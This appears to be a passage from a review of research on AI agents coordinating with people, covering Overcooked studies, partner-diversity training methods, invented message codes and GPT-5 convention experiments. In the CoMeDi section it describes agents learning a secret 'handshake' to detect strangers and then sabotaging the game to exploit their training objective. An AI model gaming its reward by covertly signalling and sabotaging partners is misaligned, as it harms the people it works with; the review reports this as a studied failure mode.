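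Self-play had already produced agents that beat experts at Go and other competitive games, and those agents had never trained with people either. Carroll and colleagues explain the difference with a simple argument. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent can choose the action with the best worst case. If u(a, b) is the agent's reward when it chooses a and its opponent chooses b, that action guarantees at least

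v = max over a of [min over b of u(a, b)]

If the opponent makes a mistake, the agent still gets at least v. In the researchers' example, the agent prepares for a reward of 3 but gets 7 because its human opponent chooses badly.

In a cooperative game, a self-play agent plays its half of the pair's best plan, so if its partner does anything else, the reward stays the same or falls. In the matching example, the agent aims for 8, but the person turns the wrong way and the team gets 1, the worst result possible. A more cautious choice might have earned less than 8 but still worked whatever the person did.

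The agent can lose points even when the person makes no mistake. Walking anticlockwise works as well as walking clockwise if both cooks do it, but an agent prepared only for clockwise traffic does worse with a partner who walks anticlockwise. The argument explains why self-play doesn't protect against surprises in cooperation, but leaves open whether those surprises come from clumsy play, slow play or a different convention.

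### Unfamiliar situations or incompatible conventions

An agent that practises with a human model learns what people tend to do, but it also sees a wider range of situations, because the model plays less predictably than a copy of the agent. Carroll and colleagues recognised that the wider range alone might explain their results, but they considered this unlikely. One of their agents replanned after each move, so it could respond sensibly in any situation, and its score still collapsed with the human proxy. Much of that collapse came from assuming that the partner would move as efficiently as possible, when people are much slower. A wrong expectation about a partner can therefore hurt performance by itself, though this one was more about speed than convention.

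In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue that unfamiliar situations are the main problem after all. They illustrate this with a variant of the cat-and-dog guessing game. Alice sees the animal and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two light bulbs, an even-numbered one that lights up for a cat and an odd-numbered one that lights up for a dog. Bob sees which bulb is lit and guesses the animal. Every button gives Bob the answer, so the players don't need a convention. Yet when the researchers trained ten pairs in self-play, the agents failed with partners from other pairs, because each Bob had seen only the bulbs his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner.

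To test the same idea in Overcooked, the researchers trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten with a wider range of starting positions. At intervals during training, they paired agents in the second group with each other, saved every tenth moment of play, and started further self-play from those moments. An agent and its copy might begin a round in a situation that two other agents had created, with onions on unusual counters or cooks in awkward places. Each agent still learned only with its own copy, so different agents could not settle on a convention together. Both groups trained for the same number of steps.

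| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with own copy | Ordinary self-play: with other runs | Varied starts: with own copy | Varied starts: with other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

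In the three kitchens where ordinary agents had trouble working with one another, varied starts eliminated 78% to 90% of the original shortfall. Part of this improvement may come from better cooking in general, since self-play scores also rose in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Even so, no pairing failed completely, whereas some ordinary pairs had delivered almost nothing.

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is a poor test of coordination with strangers. The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, because the new agents' scores with copies of themselves and with agents from other training runs still differ by 71 points in Coordination Ring and 44 in Counter Circuit. All ten agents also trained from a shared pool of situations, which may have made their habits more similar.

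The two explanations also overlap. In Coordination Ring, the unfamiliar situations probably arise because some runs learn to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. These are different conventions, but a cook who can see the whole kitchen and has practised with partners going both ways can adjust. In the lever game, practice wouldn't help, because players have to choose before they see what their partner does.

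### A kitchen where seeing everything is no longer possible

Gessler and colleagues redesigned the game so that broad experience wouldn't be enough. In OvercookedV2, cooks see only what is near them. There are several ingredients, the required recipe varies, and often only one cook can see it. Delivering the wrong dish can lose the team 20 points. In some kitchens, a cook can take a small penalty to press a button that reveals the recipe, much like the player in the original cat-and-dog game who takes a penalty to show the animal. In others, the cooks have to work out a signal during play from the feedback on their deliveries, or one cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the other puts in the pot.

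In the simpler kitchen with the button, ordinary self-play agents averaged 154 with copies of themselves and −55 with agents from other runs. Agents with varied starts averaged 156 and −17. They had seen more situations but still couldn't tell what an ingredient on the middle counter meant. Varied starts helped much more in the simpler kitchen where cooks demonstrate the recipe, raising the average with agents from other runs from 36 to 112, compared with about 170 with copies. That makes sense, because even a stranger can learn from seeing the right ingredient go into the pot. Researchers still use this kitchen, including in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026).

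### Does broader experience help with people?

OvercookedV2's experiments did not include human players. The saved situations came from the same agents that later served as test partners, so the results show that agents can learn to cope with one another's oddities, which differ from people's. Gessler and colleagues tried Carroll's published agents themselves and found that even in Cramped Room the agents could get stuck if a person left plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up and putting down the same onion. Yet for that kitchen, the table shows almost no difference between playing with a copy and playing with a stranger. Near-perfect cross-play evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent has encountered the situations people create.

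Carroll and colleagues had suggested training one agent on arbitrary kitchens to see whether self-play would then work with people. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran a very similar test in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their program can generate about 10¹⁷ different solvable kitchens. They trained an agent with a copy of itself in kitchens drawn from this range, but never in the five standard ones. They then recruited 80 people, half to play Counter Circuit and half to play Coordination Ring.

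In these unfamiliar kitchens, the agent scored higher with people than ordinary self-play agents that had trained there, and significantly higher than an agent that had trained there with a population of partners (p < 0.001). It scored lower than an agent trained with E3T, a method that uses a single kitchen and a partner that sometimes acts at random. People still rated the agent trained in many kitchens as more adaptable, more consistent and less frustrating, and it collided with them least often. After it had extra practice in the test kitchen, people rated it significantly better than the E3T agent.

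This is the best evidence that the argument about unfamiliar situations extends to people. The agent trained without human data or varied partners, so its broader experience must have caused the improvement. But that experience may also have changed its conventions. Jha and colleagues suspect that it learned to get out of a partner's way because this works in almost any kitchen. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that an agent that had to work everywhere might be forced into the same habits as people. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from coping with surprises and how much from learning a habit that people share.

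### High scores with little cooperation

One cook can make soup alone in most of these kitchens, so a good score may be weak evidence of teamwork. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) measured cooperation directly by counting how often one player's action made the other's possible.

They describe each action by the facts that must be true beforehand and the facts it makes true. For example, when a cook puts an onion on an empty counter, there is now an onion on the counter, which must be true before another cook can pick it up. If a second cook picks it up, the two actions form an interdependence. It counts as constructive if the onion ends up in a finished soup and doesn't simply go back and forth between the cooks. In these kitchens, a constructive interdependence is essentially a useful handover.

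The researchers tested four published agents (COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP), all trained with varied populations of partners. After a pilot with five people, 31 people played with the agents in two layouts: Counter Circuit, where handovers are optional, and Forced Coordination, where they are essential. The table gives averages over all the games with people. An ignored offer is an item the person made available but the agent did not take.

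| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Useful handovers | Offers ignored | Forced Coordination: score | Useful handovers | Offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

People playing with COLE scored more in Counter Circuit than in Forced Coordination but made about a sixth as many useful handovers. Across the games with people, score and useful handovers correlated strongly in Forced Coordination (r = 0.81) and weakly in Counter Circuit (r = 0.19).

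The strong correlation in Forced Coordination is less informative than it looks, because the layout practically guarantees that score and handovers rise together. Each soup requires passing three onions and a dish, and at 20 points a soup, each agent's average works out at almost exactly four useful handovers per soup. The result for Counter Circuit is more informative, because a team there can choose whether to hand items over.

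A test with a scripted partner shows more clearly that the agents missed opportunities. The scripted partner followed the quick strategy for Counter Circuit, repeatedly putting onions on the counter for the agent to cook. COLE averaged 0.6 useful handovers, while a partner following the same strategy would have reached about 4.4. HSP and FCP ignored every onion offered and scored nothing.

The measure tracks only objects, so it misses a cook who steps aside in a corridor, and it counts an onion left on a counter as an offer even if the person only wanted to put it down. A low count of handovers is not a fault in itself, because a team that divides the kitchen sensibly may need few. But an agent that usually leaves a person's onions on the counter is a poor partner for anyone who wants to use the faster strategy.

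Biswas and colleagues also used the measure as an intrinsic reward, retraining three of the methods with it added at a weight of β = 0.3. Useful handovers increased throughout training, while the task score stayed about the same as without the added reward. They describe these experiments as preliminary and didn't test the new agents with people. An agent could earn the reward through handovers that suit its training partners, so it is unclear whether it would accept a person's onions more often.

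### What changes over twenty games

Most of these studies measure how well people play with an agent they have just met. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) had people play 20 rounds with the same partner in Cramped Room to demonstrate their software for running such experiments. After exclusions, there were 23 people who had played with a fixed self-play agent and 18 pairs of people who had played together.

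The human pairs improved steadily, while the human-agent teams showed no significant change and delivered far fewer soups than two copies of the agent, which averaged 7.5 a round. The people in these teams gradually took over more of the deliveries from the agent, but this had no visible effect on the total.

McDonald and Gonzalez think the agent's skill hid people's progress, because the agent could do most of the work alone and a person who became a better cook added little. This is plausible in Cramped Room. But if the agent's score with its own copy is a fair guide to how well a team can do, the mixed teams had plenty of room to improve, so this can't be the whole explanation.

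The agent's inability to learn may also matter. Two people can both adjust until their habits fit, but a person working with a fixed agent has to do all the adjusting. If the agent copes badly with unfamiliar situations, the person may also have few useful adjustments to try. People may have taken over the deliveries for this reason, or just because they found that job more satisfying.

However, the human pairs may have improved for reasons that have little to do with conventions. Each pair had two beginners learning the controls, while each mixed team had only one. The researchers, who present the results as a proof of concept, also recruited the two groups separately, so the people in them may have differed from the start. Giving the experienced players new human partners halfway through would have helped to separate these explanations. A drop in their scores would have suggested that they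 had learned something about their original partners, whereas steady scores would have suggested that they had mostly learned to play the game.

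## Overcooked: agents trained with many partners and many conventions

Self-play agents might do better with people if they also trained with partners other than their own copies, but it isn't obvious which partners to add. Researchers have tried several approaches in Overcooked without using recordings of people.

### Fictitious Co-Play

In 2021, Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. The method first trains 32 agents in self-play from different seeds, so they can arrive at different conventions. It saves each agent before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end of training. This gives 96 practice partners, ranging from cooks who act more or less at random to experts.

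A new agent then trains with all of them, playing each game with a randomly chosen partner and earning only the task reward. The 96 partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them. This prepares it more to follow a partner than to steer one towards a better convention. The early versions also give it practice with partners that do very little.

Strouse and colleagues tested how much the early versions matter by removing them. The table shows the average number of deliveries per game across five kitchens, with three kinds of unfamiliar partner.

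| Practice partners | With a human proxy | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, middle and final versions | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Final versions only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Final versions only, with varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

An agent that practises only with the final versions still meets partners from 32 separate training runs, with their different conventions, but it makes fewer than half as many deliveries with the human proxy as an agent that also practises with earlier versions. Practising with many skilled partners evidently does not prepare an agent for one who cooks badly.

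The researchers recruited 114 participants online, and each played 20 one-minute games with a changing mix of agents and kitchens. After every two games, participants rated their preference between their last two partners. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent made more deliveries on average than teams with any other kind of agent (p < 0.001), and people preferred it to each of the others (p < 0.05). Removing the early versions lowered scores with people too (p < 0.001).

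People's preferences did not always match their scores. They made about as many deliveries with an agent from an ordinary population, whose members had all trained together, as with an agent trained with a model of a human player, but they preferred the one trained with the human model (p = 0.003).

The Fictitious Co-Play agent's behaviour suggests why people got on with it. In kitchens with two pots, it used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. It also spent more time moving than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, probably because it got stuck behind people less often. One participant noticed that some partners seemed to know they had to move around the participant, while others waited for the participant to get out of the way.

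The result is weaker evidence against using human data, because the rival agent practised with a model that had learned from half of just five recorded games per kitchen. A better model might have produced a better partner. Strouse and colleagues also warn that a more complicated game might need an unrealistically large population to cover the ways people play.

### A bonus for practice partners that differ

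Separate seeds differ only by chance, and 32 runs may produce many near-copies. Maximum-entropy population training adds an intrinsic reward to make the practice partners differ. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, describe its objective, which amounts to giving each partner

task reward + β × (−log p(a))

where p(a) is the average probability that the members of the population give to action a in the current situation. The rarer an action is in the population, the larger the bonus for taking it.

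Suppose four cooks reach a junction. Three of them turn left with probability 0.9 and the fourth with probability 0.1, so on average the population turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. The bonus, calculated with natural logarithms, is 0.36 for turning left and 1.20 for turning right, before multiplying by β. Training will make the cooks turn right more often until the two turns are about equally common, unless turning right lowers the team's reward too much.

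However, equal use of both turns does not guarantee that the cooks have different conventions. If two cooks always turn left and two always turn right, the average probability of each turn is 0.5 and the bonus is 0.69. The bonus is the same if all four cooks choose at random every time, but an agent that trains with them will never meet a partner with a consistent habit.

Only the practice partners earn the bonus. The agent that people play with trains with these partners afterwards and earns only the task reward. If people do better with this agent, the bonus has produced more useful practice partners. That result would not show how well people play with an agent that itself earns a reward for unusual actions.

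GAMMA makes additional partners from an existing population. According to *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), it trains a generative model on records of the population's play, compresses each way of playing into a short list of numbers, and samples new lists to generate partners that were never trained individually.

### Looking for conventions that clash

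Sarkar and colleagues object to measuring variety by how often agents choose different actions, because many of those differences don't affect a partner. They look instead for conventions that fail when partners follow different ones.

In one of their test games, two players each choose left or right three times without seeing each other's choices. They score if the first player starts with left and the second player finishes with left, whatever their other choices are. They also score if they produce one exact sequence that starts and finishes with right. Random play meets the first condition in one game in 4 and the second in one game in 64. When the researchers trained two pairs and rewarded them for acting differently, both pairs almost always learned the easier convention, because they could differ in the choices that don't affect the score. When the researchers instead rewarded the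 second pair for failing when matched with the first, it consistently found the harder convention.

Their method, CoMeDi, builds up a set of conventions one at a time. The first comes from ordinary self-play. For each new convention, the program finds the earlier one that works best with it and then trains the new agents to maximise

score with each other − a × score with that earlier convention + b × mixed-play score

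where a and b are weights. Without the last term, agents can get a low score with outsiders by cheating. Sarkar and colleagues describe a cook who begins by putting a plate in a strange place. A partner from the same training run picks it up, and the two then cook normally. A partner from another run carries on fetching onions, and the first cook, having identified a stranger, ruins the game. The two conventions look incompatible, although the cooks may do the rest of the job in exactly the same way. Sarkar and colleagues call such a signal a handshake.

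People don't sabotage a partner for failing to move a plate, so an agent learns little about them by practising with agents that do. Mixed-play removes the incentive to sabotage. In a mixed-play game, each player's moves come at random from either the new convention or the earlier one, up to a randomly chosen moment. The new agents then play with each other and earn the normal reward. They will therefore sometimes take over in a kitchen where nobody has picked up the plate but they can still earn points by cooperating. Since they can't tell whether their partner is a stranger, they lose points by sabotaging.

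The researchers tested this in a short game in which two players on a line of five spots score by landing on the same spot and lose heavily by stepping off the end. Without mixed-play, a player stepped off the line in 16% of games between the new convention and the old one. With b at 0.5, this never happened, and two players using the new convention earned the maximum score. With b at 1, nobody stepped off either, but 24% of the games between the two conventions were perfect, so the new convention was no longer clearly different from the old. Mixed-play can also fail in games with messages, because agents that can signal without penalty can repeat the handshake at every step and go back to sabotaging strangers.

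For Overcooked, the program produced eight conventions. The agent that people played with learned by playing with a copy of itself while also imitating all eight, so unlike a Fictitious Co-Play agent, it never practised with them as partners.

### The claim to exceed human-level performance

Sarkar and colleagues recruited 25 people online to play 40-second rounds in two kitchens with four agents, in random order. One agent was trained with ordinary self-play, one with CoMeDi, and one with CoMeDi without mixed-play. The fourth learned from partners rewarded for acting differently. The table gives the average number of dishes served.

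| Agent | Coordination Ring: with own copy | Coordination Ring: with people | Cramped Room: with own copy | Cramped Room: with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 5.36 | 3.68 | 5.52 | 4.72 |
| CoMeDi without mixed-play | 3.06 | 2.48 | 4.68 | 4.28 |
| Partners rewarded for acting differently | 1.90 | 2.24 | 2.75 | 3.36 |
| Self-play | 3.47 | 2.08 | 4.36 | 3.68 |

People did significantly better with CoMeDi than with any other agent in both kitchens, and they rated it highest on every survey question in Coordination Ring. The claim that CoMeDi surpasses human-level performance rests on a comparison with eight other people, who each played in person with the same expert, a player who had trained to adapt to different styles. These pairs averaged 3.25 dishes in Coordination Ring, compared with 3.68 for CoMeDi and its human partners (p = 0.045).

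That is thin evidence for a general claim of human-level performance. There was only one human partner, so the comparison can't show how the agent would fare against other experts. The eight players also came from a different group and played in a different setting from the 25. The order of play favoured the expert, because the eight had already practised with all the AI agents. In Cramped Room the agent's lead over the expert was clearer (p < 0.0001), but the version without mixed-play beat the expert there too. The results support the narrower claim that, in short rounds in two small kitchens, people served at least as many dishes with this agent as with one skilled human.

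The comparison with the other agents is also uneven because CoMeDi is more skilled at the game. In Cramped Room, the four agents rank in the same order with people as with copies of themselves, so differences in skill could account for the whole ranking. In Coordination Ring, skill alone can't explain the ranking, because the self-play agent comes second with its own copy and last with people. Participants complained that this agent froze or stood in their way.

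### Blocking part of the kitchen

Kang and colleagues also change the practice partners' reward, but with a penalty. Their method picks a situation from earlier play, such as a cook standing at a particular spot in the corridor, and gives the practice partner

task reward − β × (1 if the game enters that situation, otherwise 0)

In practice, the penalty grows gradually as the game approaches the blocked situation. The partner still has to make soup, so it learns a detour or a different division of work. Blocking another situation produces another way of cooking in the same kitchen.

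The main agent can learn little from some blocked partners, such as a cook who can't go near the plates and so never serves a soup. The program therefore estimates how many points each block takes off the score, ΔV, and by the end of training it chooses blocks with probability proportional to exp(−ΔV). A block that lowers the score by two points more than another is then chosen about one-seventh as often. The main agent plays half its training games with blocked partners and half with a copy of itself. It receives only the task reward and gets no information about what is blocked.

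In the study with people, 40 participants each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven kinds of agent in each of five kitchens. They didn't know which agent was which, and the order varied between participants. Scores were highest with the state-blocking agent in all five kitchens. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery, and participants agreed most strongly that they had coordinated well with it.

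The rating is useful because it comes from the players. The collision figure partly depends on the score, since collisions per delivery fall when a team delivers more, even if the cooks collide just as often. Kang and colleagues also tuned the penalty separately for each kitchen, which may have given their agent an advantage over methods with a single setting.

The table below uses their data to compare tests with machines and games with people. The first column gives their average cross-play scores over the five kitchens, and the second gives deliveries per game with people.

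| Agent | Score with other runs of the same method | Deliveries in games with people |
|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 279 | 2.9 |
| E3T | 126 | 2.6 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 108 | 2.1 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 224 | 1.4 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |

Kang and colleagues don't specify whether the delivery counts cover both players or only the agent, so small differences may mean little. But the agents' ranking changes a great deal when their partners are people instead of machines. Fictitious Co-Play ranks second with machine partners, but with people it barely beats the self-play agent. The agent trained with a maximum-entropy population ranks last with machIne partners and third with people. As in Hanabi, a researcher who chose an agent by its cross-play score could easily choose the wrong one.

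Fictitious Co-Play did poorly here and in Biswas and colleagues' games with people, which is hard to reconcile with its success in 2021. Kang and colleagues trained their version with 30 partners instead of 96, and other training details differed too. In each of these studies, the researchers who proposed a new method also trained or chose its rivals, and the new method won. The rankings therefore reflect both the methods and how much care went into each agent.

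### New partners in new kitchens

Jha and colleagues found that practice in many kitchens helps a self-play agent work with people. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combine such practice with Fictitious Co-Play. They first train a population in self-play across randomly generated kitchens, saving early, middle and late versions of each agent. They then train a new agent with 18 of these saved partners, again across many kitchens. The new agent also learns to predict the kitchen's next state, which it can only do well by anticipating its partner's move.

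Training in many environments may not be enough, as a simpler game shows. Two agents on a grid must reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained with copies of themselves on many arrangements of the goals coped well with new arrangements when their partners were familiar. When the partner was new too, they scored only about half as much as agents trained with the combined method. An agent can learn to handle new arrangements and still choose between two equally good goals by a habit that a new partner doesn't share.

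Zhang and colleagues had 73 people each play one game with each of six kinds of agent, in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The combined method earned the highest average score in both. People rated its agents the most adaptable, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way. Its agents had never trained in either kitchen, whereas those from Fictitious Co-Play, the maximum-entropy population and CoMeDi had trained in the kitchen where they played with people.

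Another rival, PACE, is more relevant to intrinsic rewards because it rewards the deployed agent itself for identifying its partner. It also scored below the combined method, but the study included no version of PACE without the reward, so we can't tell whether the reward helped or hindered people.

### More conventions, or better at coping

Any of these gains could come from the agents knowing more conventions or from their coping better with surprises, and several of the results provide evidence about which matters more to people.

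To see which of their eight conventions people seemed to follow in Coordination Ring, Sarkar and colleagues trained a classifier to match 5,000 moments from the games with people to the conventions. Fewer than half of the moments clearly matched any convention. Half of those that did matched the first one, which came from ordinary self-play, and 20 of the 25 players followed it more than any other. Yet people did worst with the self-play agent, even though it used the most popular convention, if the classifier is right. This is presumably because nobody followed that convention all the time.

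The other five players mostly followed two different conventions, and in Cramped Room hardly anyone followed the first, so knowing several conventions probably did help. But one participant complained that CoMeDi sometimes broke the flow of the game. The agent has no memory, so it can't keep to a convention it has already settled into with a person. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* addresses this by sorting practice partners into types, comparing the moves each type would make with what its current partner does, and adjusting its play to the type that fits best.

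Kang and colleagues' experiments also allow a closer comparison, between state blocking and E3T. E3T trains with a copy of itself that sometimes acts at random, which provides surprises but no deliberate variety of conventions. State blocking uses the same random actions and the same method of predicting a partner's next move, but adds blocked partners. Without the blocked partners, its average scores matched E3T's in every kitchen, so the difference between the two agents is a fair estimate of what those partners add. They raise the cross-play score between machines from 126 to 279, but deliveries in games with people only from 2.6 to 2.9. Most of the benefit for people therefore seems to have come from practice with random actions, with a smaller part from varied conventions.

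Zhang and colleagues' measurements also suggest this. They calculated how much the practice partners in each population differed in their choice of actions, where zero means no difference. CoMeDi's partners scored 0.43 across the five standard kitchens, against 0.30 for the combined method and 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play, but people scored highest with agents trained with the combined method. The measure counts the kind of difference that Sarkar and colleagues consider superficial, so the combined method's partners may still have had more useful conventions. Some of them did circle Coordination Ring clockwise and others anticlockwise.

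The combined method's agent also adjusted to its partner's skill. The researchers could tell from the agent's internal activity whether it was playing with an early, middle or late version of a partner, and their estimates became more accurate as the game went on. With human partners, the estimates loosely matched how much experience the players reported. In one situation where two pots each needed more onions, the agent dropped its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was an expert, and left the other pot to the partner. With a beginner, it tended to walk to the pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would start cooking. Adjusting to a slow partner is different from adjusting to a convention, since a beginner and an expert may agree completely about who should do what.

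The evidence from people playing Overcooked leans towards general robustness, including patience with weak partners, mattering more than conventions. Conventions may matter more in tasks with many equally good arrangements. Kang and colleagues had four agents spread out to four goals, which they can do in 24 ways. Self-play agents averaged 990 points with their own copies and 77 with agents from other runs. The average with agents from other runs rose only to 131 with E3T's random mistakes and 236 with Fictitious Co-Play, but reached 957 with state blocking. No people have yet played this game or Zhang and colleagues' two-goal game in these experiments.

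## Invented messages: whether people can learn or share a machine's code

Players in Overcooked can mostly coordinate by watching each other, and a hint in Hanabi always has a literal meaning. In other experiments, agents send symbols that mean nothing at the start of training. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes the usual setup, in which the agents share a reward and their symbols acquire meanings through play. A person who joins such a team has to learn the symbols without a list of their meanings, or help create a new code.

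### Tokens with and without neighbours

To an agent, a message is a list of numbers. Researchers who want a small, fixed vocabulary often use one-hot tokens. With nine tokens, for example, each token is a list of nine numbers, with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. Every pair of lists is the same distance apart, so a token's form gives no clue to its meaning.

Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, proposed an alternative called prototypes. The agent still picks from a fixed set of tokens, but it learns the numbers that make up each one:

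message = d × T

Here d is the one-hot choice and T is a table with one row per token, so multiplying them picks out a row. Training adjusts the rows along with the rest of the network and can move the rows for tokens with related meanings closer together.

This helps when some mistakes are worse than others. In one test, a speaker told a listener which of nine landmarks to go to, and the team lost more points the further the listener ended up from the right one. With random noise added to the messages, teams scored −100 with prototypes and −132 with one-hot tokens. Without noise, the scores were almost identical, at −65 and −66. A garbled prototype is likely to resemble the token for a nearby landmark, while a garbled one-hot token could resemble any other.

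### Finding a lost child

In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) tested whether prototypes are also easier for people. In their game, a child is lost on a 9-by-9 grid, and a parent who sees only a small area has 20 steps to find the child. The child sends a token to show where it is. Agents first learned the game with each other. Those with prototypes ended up using nine tokens, each for a different patch of the grid, and tokens with similar numbers tended to refer to nearby patches (r² ≈ 0.5).

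A person then took over one of the roles, playing 20 rounds as the child and 20 as the parent. Nobody told the players what the tokens meant. The screen showed the tokens as numbered points on a flat map, with similar prototypes close together. The map didn't line up with the grid. For example, two tokens near the map's bottom right corner stood for places in the upper part of the grid. But a player who had worked out a few tokens could guess what nearby tokens meant. Players with one-hot tokens saw the same layout with the meanings shuffled, so they had to memorise each token separately.

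After exclusions, 76 of the 106 people recruited remained. Teams took an average of 12.74 steps with prototypes and 13.64 with one-hot tokens (p = 0.017). Most of the difference came from rounds in which the person played the child and sent the message. Those rounds took an average of 13.09 steps with prototypes and 14.54 with one-hot tokens. When the person was the parent, the difference wasn't significant. Karten and colleagues suggest that a bad message from a person slowed the team more than one from the trained agent because a human parent who gets an unhelpful message keeps exploring, while the trained parent does not.

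The evidence that people learned prototypes faster comes from their reaction times. The number of steps didn't clearly fall with practice under either code, but people playing the child chose tokens more quickly over the rounds. This trend was stronger with prototypes (r = −0.24) than with one-hot tokens (r = −0.08). Quicker choices suggest learning, though people can also get quicker without choosing better.

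Prototypes may also have saved steps by making mistakes less harmful. A player who clicked the neighbour of the right prototype would usually send the parent to a nearby patch, while the same mistake on the shuffled map could send it anywhere. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from better learning. It also had no group that could write "top left", so it shows that one invented code suits people better than another, but not that either is a good way for people to communicate.

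### Sending fewer messages

Karten and colleagues also varied how often agents sent messages. In their second game, cars cross a junction without seeing each other and use messages to avoid collisions. During training, the agents earned

task reward − λ × communication penalty

where λ is a weight and the penalty depends on how far the agents stray from a set budget of messages. The penalty works as an intrinsic reward.

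When the agents worked without people, their success rate fell slightly with smaller message budgets, from 95.9% when they sent messages at every step to 94.7% with a budget of half the steps and 93.1% with a budget of 30%. When people drove one of the cars, the smaller budgets helped. The 126 people who completed the experiment got through the junction in 74.6% of rounds with constant messages, 80.1% with the half budget and 79.1% with the 30% budget. So an extra training reward can make agents better teammates for people even if it makes them slightly worse teammates for each other.

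The players didn't have to learn a code, because the software turned the messages into warning triangles on the road. An interface that simply hid some of the warnings might have helped just as much. The reported p-value of 0.026 overstates the certainty of the difference, because the test treated all 2,408 rounds as independent even though each person played about 20 of them.

### Conventions that form during a conversation

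The agents in these games had finished learning before they met people, so only the person could adapt. Language models are a useful comparison because they can change their wording during a game. Developers train them to predict text and then adjust them using people's judgements of their answers, rather than having them practise these games through self-play. Their networks don't change while they play, so they adapt only by drawing on the conversation so far.

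In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs describe tangrams, ambiguous figures made of simple geometric shapes. Each pair was two people, two copies of GPT-5, or a person and GPT-5. One partner described a figure and the other tried to pick it out from a grid of ten. Both then learned whether the choice was right, and they swapped roles. Each pair played 50 rounds in five blocks, with every figure appearing once per block. The researchers recruited 168 students and kept data from the 109 who finished.

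| Pair | Correct choices: first block | Correct choices: last block | Words per description: first block | Words per description: last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | between the other two | about 30 |

The two copies of GPT-5 did little better in the first block than the mixed pairs, so they didn't start out with a shared way of describing the figures. They had developed one by the second block, when they chose correctly 86% of the time. Their descriptions of a figure also overlapped more from one block to the next than people's did.

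People mostly compared the figures to familiar things, such as an ice skater. Jones and colleagues had another model classify the descriptions, and it labelled 68% of those from human pairs as analogies, compared with 5% of those from pairs of GPT-5 copies. The rest of GPT-5's descriptions relied wholly or partly on geometry. A person would struggle to remember more than 50 words about triangles for each of ten figures, but GPT-5 can refer back to every word of a long description and has no built-in reason to be brief.

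Players repeated more of a figure's last description if it had led to a correct choice, except when GPT-5 was describing figures to a person. In that case, success made no significant difference to how much GPT-5 repeated. People sometimes suggested short names, but GPT-5 often didn't adopt them.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether GPT-5's style was the problem. They instructed it to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. A description might begin with "leaping dancer" and a list of details, then shrink to those two words. In this experiment, 39 people played with the standard GPT-5, 39 played with GPT-5 under the new instructions and 32 pairs of people played together.

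With the instructions, mixed pairs' descriptions were no longer significantly longer than those of human pairs. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the standard version (p = 0.04) but still far below that of human pairs (p < 0.001). Mixed pairs' wording also overlapped less from block to block than human pairs' wording did. Yet 59% of people who played with the new version thought their partner was human, compared with 12% for the standard version. Two copies of GPT-5 following the same instructions gave short descriptions and were highly accurate, so short descriptions do not explain the mixed pairs' lower accuracy.

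Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar ways of interpreting what they see before they can build on each other's descriptions. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't measure how either partner interpreted the figures. They also tuned the instructions by watching GPT-5 play with a copy of itself, so instructions tuned with human partners might have worked better.

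Pairs of language models don't always develop a reliable code. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), pairs matched 12 pictures of baskets over four rounds. Partners could converse freely and kept the same roles throughout. Accuracy for two copies of GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 77%. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy fell much faster, by about 15 percentage points a round. Only human pairs improved significantly.

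Some of this decline came from GPT-5.2 sometimes describing the baskets in the wrong order, rather than from wording. The researchers had also turned off its reasoning to keep the conversation quick, whereas Jones and colleagues had left GPT-5's on at a low setting. In a few extra games with reasoning turned on, two copies of GPT-5.2 still got at least 92% right in the last round. How well two copies work together may depend on the settings, but mixed pairs did poorly in both studies.

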